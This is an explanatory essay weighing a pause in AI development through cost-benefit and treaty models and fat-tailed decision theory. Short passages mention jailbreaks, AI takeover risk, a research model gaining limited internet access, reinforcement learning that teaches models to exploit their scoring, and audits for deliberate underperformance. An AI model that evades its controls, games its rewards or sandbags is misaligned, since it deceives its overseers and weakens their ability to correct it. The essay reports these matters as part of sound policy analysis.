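In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström criticises Bostrom for counting only people alive today, and only how long and how well they live. Many people also care about what happens after they die. Bostrom acknowledges that old people care about their grandchildren, but argues that young people care about their parents too, so the effects roughly cancel out. Häggström replies that this still leaves out future generations.

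Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. This is a guess rather than a survey result, and people who are old or seriously ill might answer differently. Bostrom acknowledges that they have more to gain from an early launch than young and healthy people do. Averaging everyone's life expectancy hides this conflict between the two groups.

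The strongest part of the criticism concerns consent. Nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone, whereas a heart patient can refuse an operation. Häggström thinks developers should get the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before launching, and objects that Bostrom never discusses consent. A majority vote would still put the minority at risk, but it would be a more reasonable way to decide than relying on the judgement of a few company leaders. However, a vote would be hard to organise, and people would go on dying in the meantime.

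### Whether the benefits would arrive

In the models, a launch either kills everyone or gives everyone a much longer life. A superintelligence might instead obey a small group and do little for anyone else, or make life worse than it is now. On the other hand, Bostrom points out that a misaligned system wouldn't necessarily kill everyone.

Longer life is also uncertain, since new treatments need clinical trials, factories and doctors. But a lag makes little difference to the choice between launching now and never launching. If the treatments took ten years to reach people after a launch, the threshold would fall only from 97.1% to 96.4%. If they had only a one in ten chance of ever working, and people otherwise lived 40 years as before, the threshold would still be about 77%.

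This shows a weakness in the argument. A very large benefit can justify a very large risk even if the benefit is unlikely, much as eternal bliss does in Pascal's Wager. Rendall's demand for a causal mechanism should therefore apply to far-fetched benefits too. Curing diseases has a plausible mechanism, because AI can speed up biological research. The claim that AI could nearly end death from old age is more speculative.

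The benefits might also arrive without superintelligence. For example, if people became confident that medicine would soon slow ageing by 90%, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, since most people alive today would live to benefit from it. Specialised AI tools for medicine could therefore reduce the losses from pausing more general systems.

Wealth is a much weaker reason than health for taking a risk with everyone's life. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) models an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% yearly chance of ending humanity. If the value of extra consumption falls slowly as people get richer (logarithmic utility), the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer but carry a one in three chance of extinction. If it falls somewhat faster, the best choice is to stop after four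 and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the best choice in both cases is not to run the AI at all.

Someone who is already comfortable gains little from more consumption but loses everything by dying, so more consumption alone does not justify large risks. Jones finds that longer lives can, since both the benefit and the danger are then matters of life and death. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds that the acceptable risk depends heavily on how much people dislike risk, and concludes that society spends far too little on AI safety.

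### How AI is changing biological risks

The extinction model treats background risk as fixed, but AI can raise or lower it long before anyone builds a superintelligence. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters with strong records how language models might change the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

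In Forecasting Research's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the chance of such an epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving problems in laboratory experiments. If these annual chances held for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% in the first case and 14% in the second. Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

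These are forecasts and not measurements, and passing a test is easier than making a weapon. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would also be far from human extinction. Still, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* says that several developers strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons.

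The same experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. They put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, and at 0.4% if two safeguards were also in place. Developers would keep their most capable models from being freely downloadable and protect them against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules), and major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Both measures are possible without superintelligence and would make a pause safer.

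A pause alone would stop new models from adding to this danger but leave existing ones in use. Bostrom thinks systems just short of superintelligence are more likely to raise death rates than lower them at first, because weapons could spread faster than medicines could get through trials. That is a reason to keep a pause short if it begins once such systems exist, but it could equally be a reason to pause before anyone builds them.

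### Cyberattack and cyberdefence

AI's protective value is easiest to see in computer security. AI agents can identify 77% of real software vulnerabilities in controlled tests, according to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This ability helps whoever finds a flaw first, whether a defender who repairs it or an attacker who uses it to break in. Criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI in their operations.

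According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models can complete half of a set of apprentice-level security tasks, up from 10% in early 2024. The later figure is for models from 2025, and newer ones are more capable. The report's assessment is that the overall balance between attack and defence is uncertain, but that AI's attacking abilities are currently improving faster. Attackers need only one unfixed flaw, while defenders have to find the flaws and get repairs installed on every machine, which may take much longer.

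Restrictions on AI can hurt defenders too. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards* explains that it is difficult to block harmful uses without also slowing the development of agents that find weaknesses before attackers do. A pause on all AI would give up some of this protection, while attackers could keep using the models they already had. Giving defenders early access to new models, and time to fix the weaknesses they find before a wider release, would preserve more of that protection.

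## How a pause in AI development could itself raise catastrophic risk

Besides giving up protection, a pause can create new dangers. Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, and five of them could end in catastrophe. Unused computing power could build up and later drive abrupt progress. Work could move to less careful developers or go underground. Countries could come into conflict over enforcement. The system that enforces the pause could become oppressive. A temporary halt could become permanent. Most of the other nine would weaken safety work without being catastrophic. For example, people might decide an early pause had been pointless and then refuse a later one they needed.

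How serious these dangers are depends on who pauses. Bostrom worries least about a leading developer that spends part of its lead on extra precautions, because nobody has to enforce such a pause and it ends when a competitor catches up. But the lead may be only a few months long, so the pause may be too. A government can impose a longer pause on its own companies, though it might exempt the military. An international ban could avoid that problem, but it is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue elsewhere.

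### The case for a long halt

The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that advanced AI development should stop because superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. As Bostrom describes their proposal, nations would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms, under a treaty with no end date. Yudkowsky and Soares still seem to want superintelligence after a very long delay, and they suggest that genetically engineered geniuses could help people build it safely.

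If advocates of a halt are right about the danger of AI, a halt can create a serious risk of its own and still be the better choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building superintelligence now has a 95% chance of causing extinction, and that a halt has a 20% chance of leading to another, equally severe catastrophe. The halt is then far safer. Someone who puts the danger from AI at 10% would conclude that building it is safer, given the same 20% risk from a halt.

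The case for more time holds even if catastrophe isn't nearly certain. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that at every stage developers need enough time to make sure the next systems they build won't destroy humanity. Even if AI does most of the safety research, the time available still matters. If the work takes years, a pause of a few months won't be enough.

Some later proposals have an end date. Under Plan A, which the economist Li Gan summarises in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause in 2035, when AI reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help develop the tools for slowing AI, but not asking anyone to slow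 down yet. The letter states that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

### Four ways to slow a developer

About a week later, the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which set out four rules the US government could impose on US companies.

| Rule | Example | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power goes to serving outside customers | Companies stockpile training data beforehand, and people keep making models more efficient |
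| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Companies keep their best methods out of research they must publish, which makes it less useful |
| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
| Limit on risk | At most a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as outside assessors judge it | Assessors make mistakes or give in to pressure |

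The group considers the limit on risk the best of the four if governments can make it work, since slowing down is only a means of reducing danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models an 18-month scenario, supplied by the group, that ends when AI outperforms top experts at nearly every mental task. In that scenario, a limit on risk might cut the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

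The AI Futures Project admits that even a 1% monthly risk is enormously high. By comparison, US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group's members all favour slowing AI development aggressively once AI can automate software engineering, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030, but only some think it would clearly help to start now.

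### Overhang and abrupt progress

An overhang forms when companies stop training stronger models but chip factories keep running and researchers keep finding better algorithms. When the pause ends, developers can use all the accumulated chips and algorithms at once. AI might then advance several levels in the time it would otherwise have taken to advance one, leaving little time to notice and fix problems. Bostrom adds that people would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems. In an extreme case, the pause would last until anyone could run a dangerous model on a home computer, and no government could control it.

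Computing power would quadruple during a one-year pause if it doubled every six months, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, also by Gan, assumes. That is roughly the pace at which the amount used to train AI models has grown since the early 2010s.

Gan's model shows what this does to the total danger. At any moment, the monthly rate at which catastrophe strikes is:

(h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

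Here h is the state risk from running the current model, k is the transition risk for each unit of added capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Both h and k are higher for more capable models. If H is the sum of the monthly rates over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%, so H is about 1.39.

Even if safety research achieves nothing, an early pause can lower the risk in the model if computing power grows. If computing power stayed the same, a pause would only add state risk. But if computing power quadruples, research goes twice as fast, so a lab that pauses for 12 months at the start finishes only about five months late. Waiting adds 0.028 to H, because the first model isn't very dangerous, and passing more quickly through the later, more dangerous levels subtracts 0.201. The chance of catastrophe falls from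 75% to about 70%. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the lab has to wait with a more dangerous model.

In this case the overhang makes the pause safer, contrary to what critics fear. This result assumes that a step to a more capable model is equally dangerous however fast the lab takes it. If taking a step twice as fast made it twice as dangerous, and Gan's other numbers stayed the same, the faster catch-up would add about 0.29 to H. The same pause would then raise the chance of catastrophe to about 78%. Nobody has measured which assumption is closer to the truth, but the second seems more plausible for dangers that people need time to discover.

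Supporters of a pause can answer that nobody has to use the overhang all at once. After a year's pause, a lab in Gan's model could develop AI at the original speed with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. This requires rules that stay in force after the pause ends, which would be hardest to keep if the pause ended because an agreement collapsed. The AI Futures Project worries about that case and has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" between countries as a response, but a threat to destroy another country's data centres could itself lead to war.

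### Gan's ceiling and deadline

Governments that slow AI may want to promise both that the danger will stay low and that the delay will be short. Gan asks when they can keep both promises. The first promise is a ceiling on the monthly danger. In the main example, this ceiling is 0.0492 for the whole industry, or about 1.6% per company if there are three. The second is that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. This deadline represents the time a rival would need to catch up.

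Whether both are possible depends on how productive safety research is, and nobody knows that. The calculation has four steps:

1. With no safety knowledge, the final model's state risk would be 2.82 a month, so catastrophe would strike after about 11 days on average. That is 57 times the ceiling.
2. Reducing the danger by a factor of 57 means halving it about 5.8 times.
3. At the productivity Gan infers from the AI Futures Project's example, each halving takes at least 2.9 months, even if the lab spends all its computing power on safety. The whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months.
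4. The lab has 30 months, which is the original 18 plus the 12 that the deadline allows. If research is less than 57% as productive as the example implies, no plan can keep both promises.

Gan then describes a plan that can work, in which the lab spends its first year entirely on safety research and then develops AI along the original path, one year late. Development needs only an eighth of the lab's computing power, and the rest continues to go to safety research. The table shows how the outcome depends on the productivity of safety research, where 100% is the productivity in the example.

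| Productivity | Can a lab keep both promises? | Chance of catastrophe | Loss of services to customers over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 57% | No | – | – |
| 57% to 69% | Unknown | – | – |
| 69% | Yes, by learning for a year first | 8% | 13% |
| 100% | Yes, with the same plan | 2% | 13% |
| 100% | Yes, with a cheaper plan that learns for 7.5 months | 8% | 4.1% |

Losing 13% of five years' services for a fall from 75% to 8% looks like a good trade, but all of that loss comes early, and customers would get nothing for the first two and a half years. The plan also depends on early safety research still working on much stronger models. If half of that knowledge became useless, learning first would deliver both promised results only if research were more productive than the example implies.

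The model's inputs are judgements. Gan notes that one group of forecasters put the risk of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. If the starting risk were lower and the ceiling fell in proportion, the 57% and 69% thresholds would stay the same, but the plan would have less risk to remove. The model also assumes that labs obey the rules, and it includes the rival only as a fixed deadline.

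A monthly ceiling on risk also limits the total risk less than it seems to. If the monthly risk stayed just under the ceiling for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77%. The plan's total risk is much lower only because the monthly risk stays far below the ceiling most of the time.

The calculation gives some support to a long halt. If safety research is half as productive as the example implies, a lab that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling finishes 25 months late. If it is a quarter as productive, the delay is 52 months. No country can accept such delays while a rival is a year behind, so anyone who expects safety research to be slow has a reason to want an international agreement.

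### Less careful developers and secret programmes

A pause in one country can push AI development towards governments that refuse to join or companies that hide their work. If only careful developers stop, careless ones may be the first to build the most dangerous systems. Bostrom points out that a military exemption could have a similar effect within one country, because AI work would move into secret programmes with less outside oversight, more interest in weapons and perhaps less skill in safety. This could also make it easier for a small group to seize power.

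The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped. It argues that much of China's progress comes from copying American methods and training on the outputs of American models, so a US pause would slow China too. A pause would also give US companies time to improve their security, since a rival might now steal a superhuman system soon after they built it. The United States could resume development if China came too close.

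That is a reasonable defence of a pause of some months, if the estimates are about right. Gan adds a rival to the model and finds that, if the rival keeps racing, two ways of slowing down lower the risk from the leader's own AI but raise the risk to the world. One is a ceiling on monthly danger, and the other is a rule that only older models may help with AI research. Both slow the leader mainly near the end of the period, when the rival can draw level with AI that is already very capable. Minimum shares of computing power spread the delay more evenly.

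The AI Futures Project, like Bostrom, prefers to delay most of the slowdown until a late stage. They may be right that a month of research is most valuable then, but a late pause may also give a rival its best opportunity, as Gan argues. Slowing down late is therefore much safer if the rival slows down too.

### Conflict over enforcement

An agreement between countries deals with that problem but gives each side a reason to cheat, since it gains by secretly continuing while the other stops. Bostrom fears that some countries would cheat, or that accusations of cheating would lead to conflict. Even false accusations could do so, because a government that can't tell whether its rival is cheating may act on suspicion.

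Gan's second paper explains why this could get worse during a pause. Suppose one country is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. The leader can use those months to discover a secret programme and restart its own. But computing power keeps growing, so a secret programme could move faster each month. Two years into the pause, the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up.

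In Gan's example, the agreement is worth keeping for both countries as long as catching up takes at least 6.9 months. If it takes less, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than a country gains by cooperating. The agreement reaches that point after 18.9 months. It lasts 25.5 months if both countries also do verified safety research, and 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement isn't worth signing.

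Plan A's pause would last 60 months. A pause that long would need much cheaper monitoring, a faster response to cheating or some limit on the growth of computing power, but Gan doesn't conclude that it must fail, since the payoffs and costs in the model are assumptions. The model leaves out war, so a government that discovers cheating restarts development. Restarting would still be dangerous, because both countries would then be racing with the computing power built up during the pause.

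Supporters of an agreement can point out that rivals have made such deals before. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons, and nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Gan notes that cooperation is easier when the parties are few and share a large stake, as two leading AI powers would. But arms control is rare, partly because the openness needed to prove that a country is complying can also reveal its weaknesses. A secret AI programme may also be harder to find than a missile silo, especially if better algorithms reduce the number of chips it needs.

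### A control apparatus that becomes oppressive

Enforcing a pause requires inspectors, records of who owns advanced chips, and the power to punish violators. A government could turn these against its opponents, and a world body strong enough to stop AI development everywhere might be strong enough to impose much else. Bostrom mentions that such a system might eventually lead to some form of global totalitarianism. In *The Precipice*, Ord counts a permanent global tyranny as an existential catastrophe, even if everyone survives.

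No one has run an enforcement system like this, so the evidence is indirect. Plan A asks for fairly narrow monitoring, which would cover a small number of very large buildings rather than the general public. Countries would declare their computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited ones. The AI Futures Project also suggests that AI systems could do some of the auditing and then have their memories wiped, so that they reported only whether a company had broken the rules.

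Rules can be easier to misuse when they leave more to officials' judgement. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a government could use a limit on risk to punish a company it disliked, because nobody could prove that an assessor's estimate was biased. Minimum shares of computing power apply equally to every company and are easier to check.

A longer halt needs stronger controls because, as algorithms improve, smaller collections of chips become dangerous and inspectors have to monitor more computers. Yudkowsky and Soares would slow this by also banning research into better algorithms. The ban would limit the overhang too, but governments would have to police scientists' ideas, papers and conversations, so the halt that best limits the overhang may also do the most harm to political freedom.

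### A halt that never ends

A halt could become permanent without anyone intending it. Bostrom compares this with a swimmer who decides to go in but hesitates at the edge of cold water. The discomfort is immediate and the benefit comes later, so waiting a moment longer always seems attractive. When the day set for launching superintelligence came, people might postpone it, and do so again on each new date.

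A pause can be extended endlessly even if everyone is consistent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they have good reason to wait a few decades. By then, younger people have replaced them and have the same reason to wait. Bostrom thinks competition, which makes a pause hard to keep, would probably prevent endless delay. He worries more about a single dominant power or an international body that controls the timing.

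A pause could expire automatically unless governments voted to renew it, but they could keep renewing it. A fixed end date might also arrive before AI was safe. Supporters of a halt can reply that, unlike extinction, a ban that lasts too long can still be reversed. This reply is strong if only a few decades are lost, but weaker if the halt is permanent.

A pause would leave existing dangers in place indefinitely, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out. At a risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would have about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years, and over a long enough period catastrophe would become almost certain. In their simplest model, people pass through a series of technological states, each with its own yearly risk, and moving faster reduces the total risk because people spend less time in each state.

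Gan's model gives a similar result if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, a rule on shares of computing power that uses up the whole 12-month delay raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a rule on older models raises it by 16.8 points.

Going faster does not change the total transition risk if each dangerous experiment has a fixed chance of causing catastrophe, because it only brings the experiments forward. Never running them avoids that risk. A permanent halt on superintelligence alone might therefore be safer than the general stagnation that Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn about, if other technologies could provide the protection that superintelligence would have provided.

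Their case for speed also depends on protection keeping pace with progress, and they give an example in which it doesn't. The yearly danger is A × x, where A is the level of technology and x falls as safety improves. Suppose that after t years A is (1 + t)^m, and x is 1/(1 + t)^2 whatever happens to technology. If technology stands still (m = 0), the total danger over all future years is 1, which means a 37% chance of survival. If it advances slowly (m = 0.5), the total is 2 and the chance falls to 14%. If m is 1 or more, the total is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

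The disagreement is largely about whether AI becomes safer mainly through years of research, in which case slowing AI helps, or mainly through wealth and new technology, in which case slowing everything down does harm. AI safety research probably needs both time and capable models to study, which is a reason to slow the most dangerous systems while continuing to work with weaker ones.

### The pauses and proposals of 2026

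OpenAI has already tried short pauses. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026) that on 18 August 2026 the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for success). From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its most advanced training now has no live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

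These pauses show that a leading company can stop its most important work at short notice, make specific repairs and start again. They are also evidence against the idea that any halt will be hard to end. But they were the kind of pause that Bostrom considers least dangerous, in which a company stops voluntarily and competition limits how long it can wait. A treaty that forbids everyone to continue would remove that competitive pressure to resume.

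OpenAI's pauses provide almost no evidence about overhang. If computing power doubles every six months, it grows by about 4% in 11 days, compared with 300% in a year. Eleven days was also too short for a rival several months behind to catch up, or for work to move to another country. OpenAI was enforcing its own decision, so the pauses didn't test inspections, accusations of cheating or government control. Nobody can tell how much danger the pauses removed, because nobody knows what would have happened without them.

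According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a more lasting arrangement on 30 November. AI companies would agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. The suggested measure was perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Unlike a pause, this arrangement would let development continue whenever the safeguards are ready. It leaves open who decides, but OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that the pace of AI should be a matter for democratic governments, not any one company.

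Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI. This suggests that rivals can at least begin to cooperate. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to manipulate, and that relying on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

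The last objection is that the limit could itself create a risk. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company near the limit would therefore have a reason to move computing power from text prediction to reinforcement learning, where it could keep improving the model without breaking the rule. This training can also teach a model to exploit flaws in how its trainers score it. The limit might then slow the kind of progress that is easy to measure while speeding up a kind that is harder to control.

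A better measure could reduce this problem. The AI Futures Project recommends a combined score from many tests, including some that companies can't see in advance, and suggests that auditors check whether a company has trained a model to do badly on purpose. Such tests would make a limit harder to evade. But auditors would need access to companies' unreleased models and would have to keep changing the tests as companies found new ways to improve their models.

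## Comparing two fat-tailed risks with numbers

People usually compare two risky options by expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. The option with the lower expected loss is better. This method fails if the tails are fat enough, because both sums can be infinite. Economists first argued about this problem over climate change, where they mostly considered the danger of doing too little. The problem is harder when either choice could lead to catastrophe.

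### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman proved the dismal theorem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). It concerns how much people should give up today to guarantee a little extra consumption in a future that might be disastrously poor. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sets out its assumptions, which in plain terms are:

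- As people get poorer, an extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable to them, without limit.
- Future consumption is uncertain, and nobody knows how widely it could vary. Weitzman links this spread to how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases.
- People have only a limited number of observations from which to learn the spread, and nothing they know beforehand rules out a very large one.

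Under these assumptions, there is no limit to what people should give up.

The proof compares how fast probabilities fall with how fast the harm grows. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve. If people knew the curve's spread, its tail would be thin. With only a few observations, they have to allow for many possible spreads, and averaging over these gives a tail that falls only as a power. More observations thin the tail, but it stays fat however many observations they make. The value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially as the logarithm falls. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the probabilities multiplied by the values add up to infinity.

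Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives a simpler version in which a fat tail isn't enough by itself. Let c be future consumption. Near zero, suppose that the probability density shrinks in proportion to c^k and that the value of an extra unit grows in proportion to 1/c^α, where α measures how much people dislike risk. The total is infinite only if:

α ≥ k + 1

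If k is 3, for example, α has to be at least 4, which Nordhaus thinks is higher than people's normal aversion to risk.

Nordhaus then looked for fat tails in economic history, using ten-year changes in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half in 1.1% of cases. The tail index was about 4.2 for all falls of more than 15%, and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. Nordhaus concluded that these tails are not fat enough for the dismal theorem to apply. The comparison may be too reassuring, though, because a ruined country can get food and loans from intact countries, which nobody could do after a global catastrophe.

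*Testing the dismal theorem* instead estimates the tail index of published figures for the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide. Results from two of three well-known climate-economy models do not support the theorem, but those from the third do if people give enough weight to the future. These tails come partly from the modellers' assumptions, so they are weak evidence about the world.

### Nordhaus's objection and Weitzman's reply

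Nordhaus objected that the theorem would apply to far too many dangers. Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe* quotes his list, which includes runaway computer systems, nuclear proliferation, asteroids, alien invaders and enslavement by advanced robots. These are all at least as uncertain as climate change, so anyone who accepted the theorem would face "the infinity of infinitely bad outcomes".

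Nordhaus also imagines that $10 trillion could deflect a killer asteroid. If losing all consumption were infinitely bad, people should spend the money even if the chance of a hit were one in 10^1,000,000. In practice, societies accept tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

Weitzman replied in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) that nobody would pay an infinite amount. The infinity formally expresses that uncertainty about extremes can outweigh everything else in the analysis. An economist can easily remove it by capping the loss or cutting off the tail. The result is then finite but very large, and its size depends on where the economist puts the cap or cutoff. There is little evidence about where either belongs.

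Weitzman later roughly calculated how large the number might be. Americans act as if avoiding a death were worth about $10 million, or 200 years of average income. Weitzman's fat-tailed curve for very high greenhouse gas levels gives a 1 in 20 chance of 10°C of warming. If that estimate is right and such warming would end humanity, each person should pay about ten years' income to avoid it. Weitzman called this figure extraordinarily sensitive to its assumptions.

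The reply answers the most damaging part of Nordhaus's objection. Probabilities still matter if losses are finite, as in Rendall's answer to the comparison with Pascal's Wager. Weitzman also thought that only about half a dozen other dangers were serious rivals to climate change, but Ensia's *how does climate stack up against other worst case scenarios*, an extract from a book he co-wrote, acknowledges that they are hard to rank.

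### The costs of the policy

The theorem doesn't include any policies, so it can't show which policy is best. The danger of warming doesn't justify every sacrifice. For example, ending fossil fuel use within weeks would cause mass starvation, because farmers need those fuels to grow and transport enough food. The calculation therefore has to include the costs of climate policy and any catastrophe the policy might cause. Weitzman agreed that people should also weigh the tail risks of proposed solutions, and gave the example of buried carbon dioxide escaping.

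Even an infinite expected loss can be irrelevant to a decision, because the decision depends on how much a policy changes the tail. Nordhaus points out that if no policy could stop the worst asteroids, for instance, the worst losses would be the same whatever people did.

Millner finds that including a policy sometimes solves the problem. If people could be certain of having some extra consumption in the future, they could never end up with nothing, and the best sacrifice today would be less than everything they have. But emissions cuts can't guarantee this, since warming could still be catastrophic. Suppose that the probability density of extreme warming T falls as T^−g, that consumption falls as T^−γ, and that η measures aversion to risk. Average welfare is then finite only if:

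g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

In one common model of climate sensitivity, g is 2. With a standard estimate of damage, where γ is 2, average welfare is finite only if η is below 1.5. With a steeper estimate, where γ is 6.7, η must be below 1.15. Ordinary aversion to risk can put η above either limit. If emissions cuts made extreme warming less likely but left g at 2, the expected loss could be infinite with or without the cuts.

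If two options both have infinite expected losses, subtracting one loss from the other gives no answer, even when one option is plainly worse. For example, both options could have fat tails of the same shape, but one could be five times as likely to cause any given large loss.

### Two options and a cap

Suppose option A has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and option B has a 5% chance. A disaster means a loss of at least one unit, which could be a number of deaths or an amount of money. A's losses have a tail index of 0.8 and B's have an index of 0.9, so disasters are rarer under A but more likely to become enormous. For any x of 1 or more, the chances of a loss above x are:

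A: 0.01 × x^−0.8

B: 0.05 × x^−0.9

Both expected losses are infinite. To get finite ones, suppose that losses can't exceed a cap C. If p is the chance of a disaster and a is the tail index, the expected loss is:

p × [1 + (C^(1 − a) − 1) / (1 − a)]

For option A with a cap C of a million, C^0.2 is 15.85. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 0.2 gives about 74.2, adding 1 gives 75.2, and multiplying by 0.01 gives an expected loss of 0.75.

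| Cap on losses | Expected loss under A | Expected loss under B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units | 0.16 | 0.55 | A |
| 1 million units | 0.75 | 1.54 | A |
| 1 trillion units | 12.5 | 7.5 | B |

The ranking reverses when the cap reaches about 3.9 billion units, although the chances of smaller losses stay the same. With a cap of a trillion, about 94% of A's expected loss comes from the part of losses above a million units, even though the chance of a loss that large is about one in six million.

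The cap can depend on whose deaths count. If a unit is a thousand deaths, killing all 8 billion people alive today would be a loss of 8 million units. With that cap, A is better, with an expected loss of about 1.2 units against 2.0 for B. Someone who also counts future people who would never be born might set the cap much higher, and B is better if the cap is above 3.9 trillion lives.

If both options had the same tail index, the cap wouldn't affect the ranking. The bracketed part of the formula would be the same for both, so A's expected loss would be a fifth of B's at every cap. With a cap of a trillion, changing A's index from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers its expected loss from 12.5 to 1.5.

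Not knowing the indexes doesn't always prevent a ranking either. If each option's index is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.9, the two tails have the same shape on average, and A is again better at every cap. But the ranking can depend on the cap when one option's index is more uncertain than the other's. If B's index is certainly 0.9, while A's has a one in ten chance of being 0.8 and is otherwise 0.9, B becomes better, though only with a cap above about 10^19 units. Weitzman used similar reasoning to argue that someone unsure whether to use a fat-tailed or a thin-tailed model should lean towards the fat-tailed one. When both options could be catastrophic, this argument has to be applied to both.

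### The overtaking criterion

Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, describe two ways to compare losses that have no finite average. One, the overtaking criterion, adapts a method economists use to compare plans with no end date. It orders each option's outcomes from best to worst, compares the losses at the same level of probability, and adds up the differences, starting with the mildest outcomes. This avoids subtracting one infinite total from another. An option is worse if its running total of losses eventually exceeds the other's and stays higher.

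| Chance of a loss at least this large | Loss under A | Loss under B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 18 units | 77 units |
| 1 in 1 million | 100,000 units | 170,000 units |
| 1 in 1 billion | 560 million units | 360 million units |

B has the larger losses until the two tail curves cross, where 0.01 × x^−0.8 equals 0.05 × x^−0.9. At that point x^0.1 is 5, so x is 5^10, or about 9.8 million units. The chance of a loss at least that large is about one in 39 million under either option. For rarer outcomes, A has the larger losses, and the gap keeps growing. A's running total overtakes B's once it includes outcomes as rare as about one in six billion.

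The overtaking criterion therefore favours B, and would do so even if A had only a one in a billion chance of causing a disaster, because the fatter tail always overtakes the thinner one eventually. That makes it a poor guide for real decisions, since it relies on the tail curves at losses far larger than any observed, and perhaps larger than any possible. Millner applies the same idea to climate policies that all have infinite expected losses, and finds that if any of them is best, it must be the one that spends all of today's income.

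### Stochastic dominance

The other method is stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is never more likely to exceed any given loss and is less likely to exceed at least one. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) illustrates this with two tickets for a coin toss, one paying $1 for heads and the other $2 for tails. The tails ticket dominates because it offers the same chance of at least $1 and a better chance of $2, although the heads ticket pays more if the coin lands heads.

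If losses have no cap, neither A nor B dominates, because A is less likely than B to exceed any given loss below about 9.8 million units but more likely to exceed any given loss above that. If losses are capped below 9.8 million, A dominates, and choosing it doesn't require calculating an average loss or deciding how much to dislike risk. A also dominates with any cap, or none, if the two tail indexes are equal.

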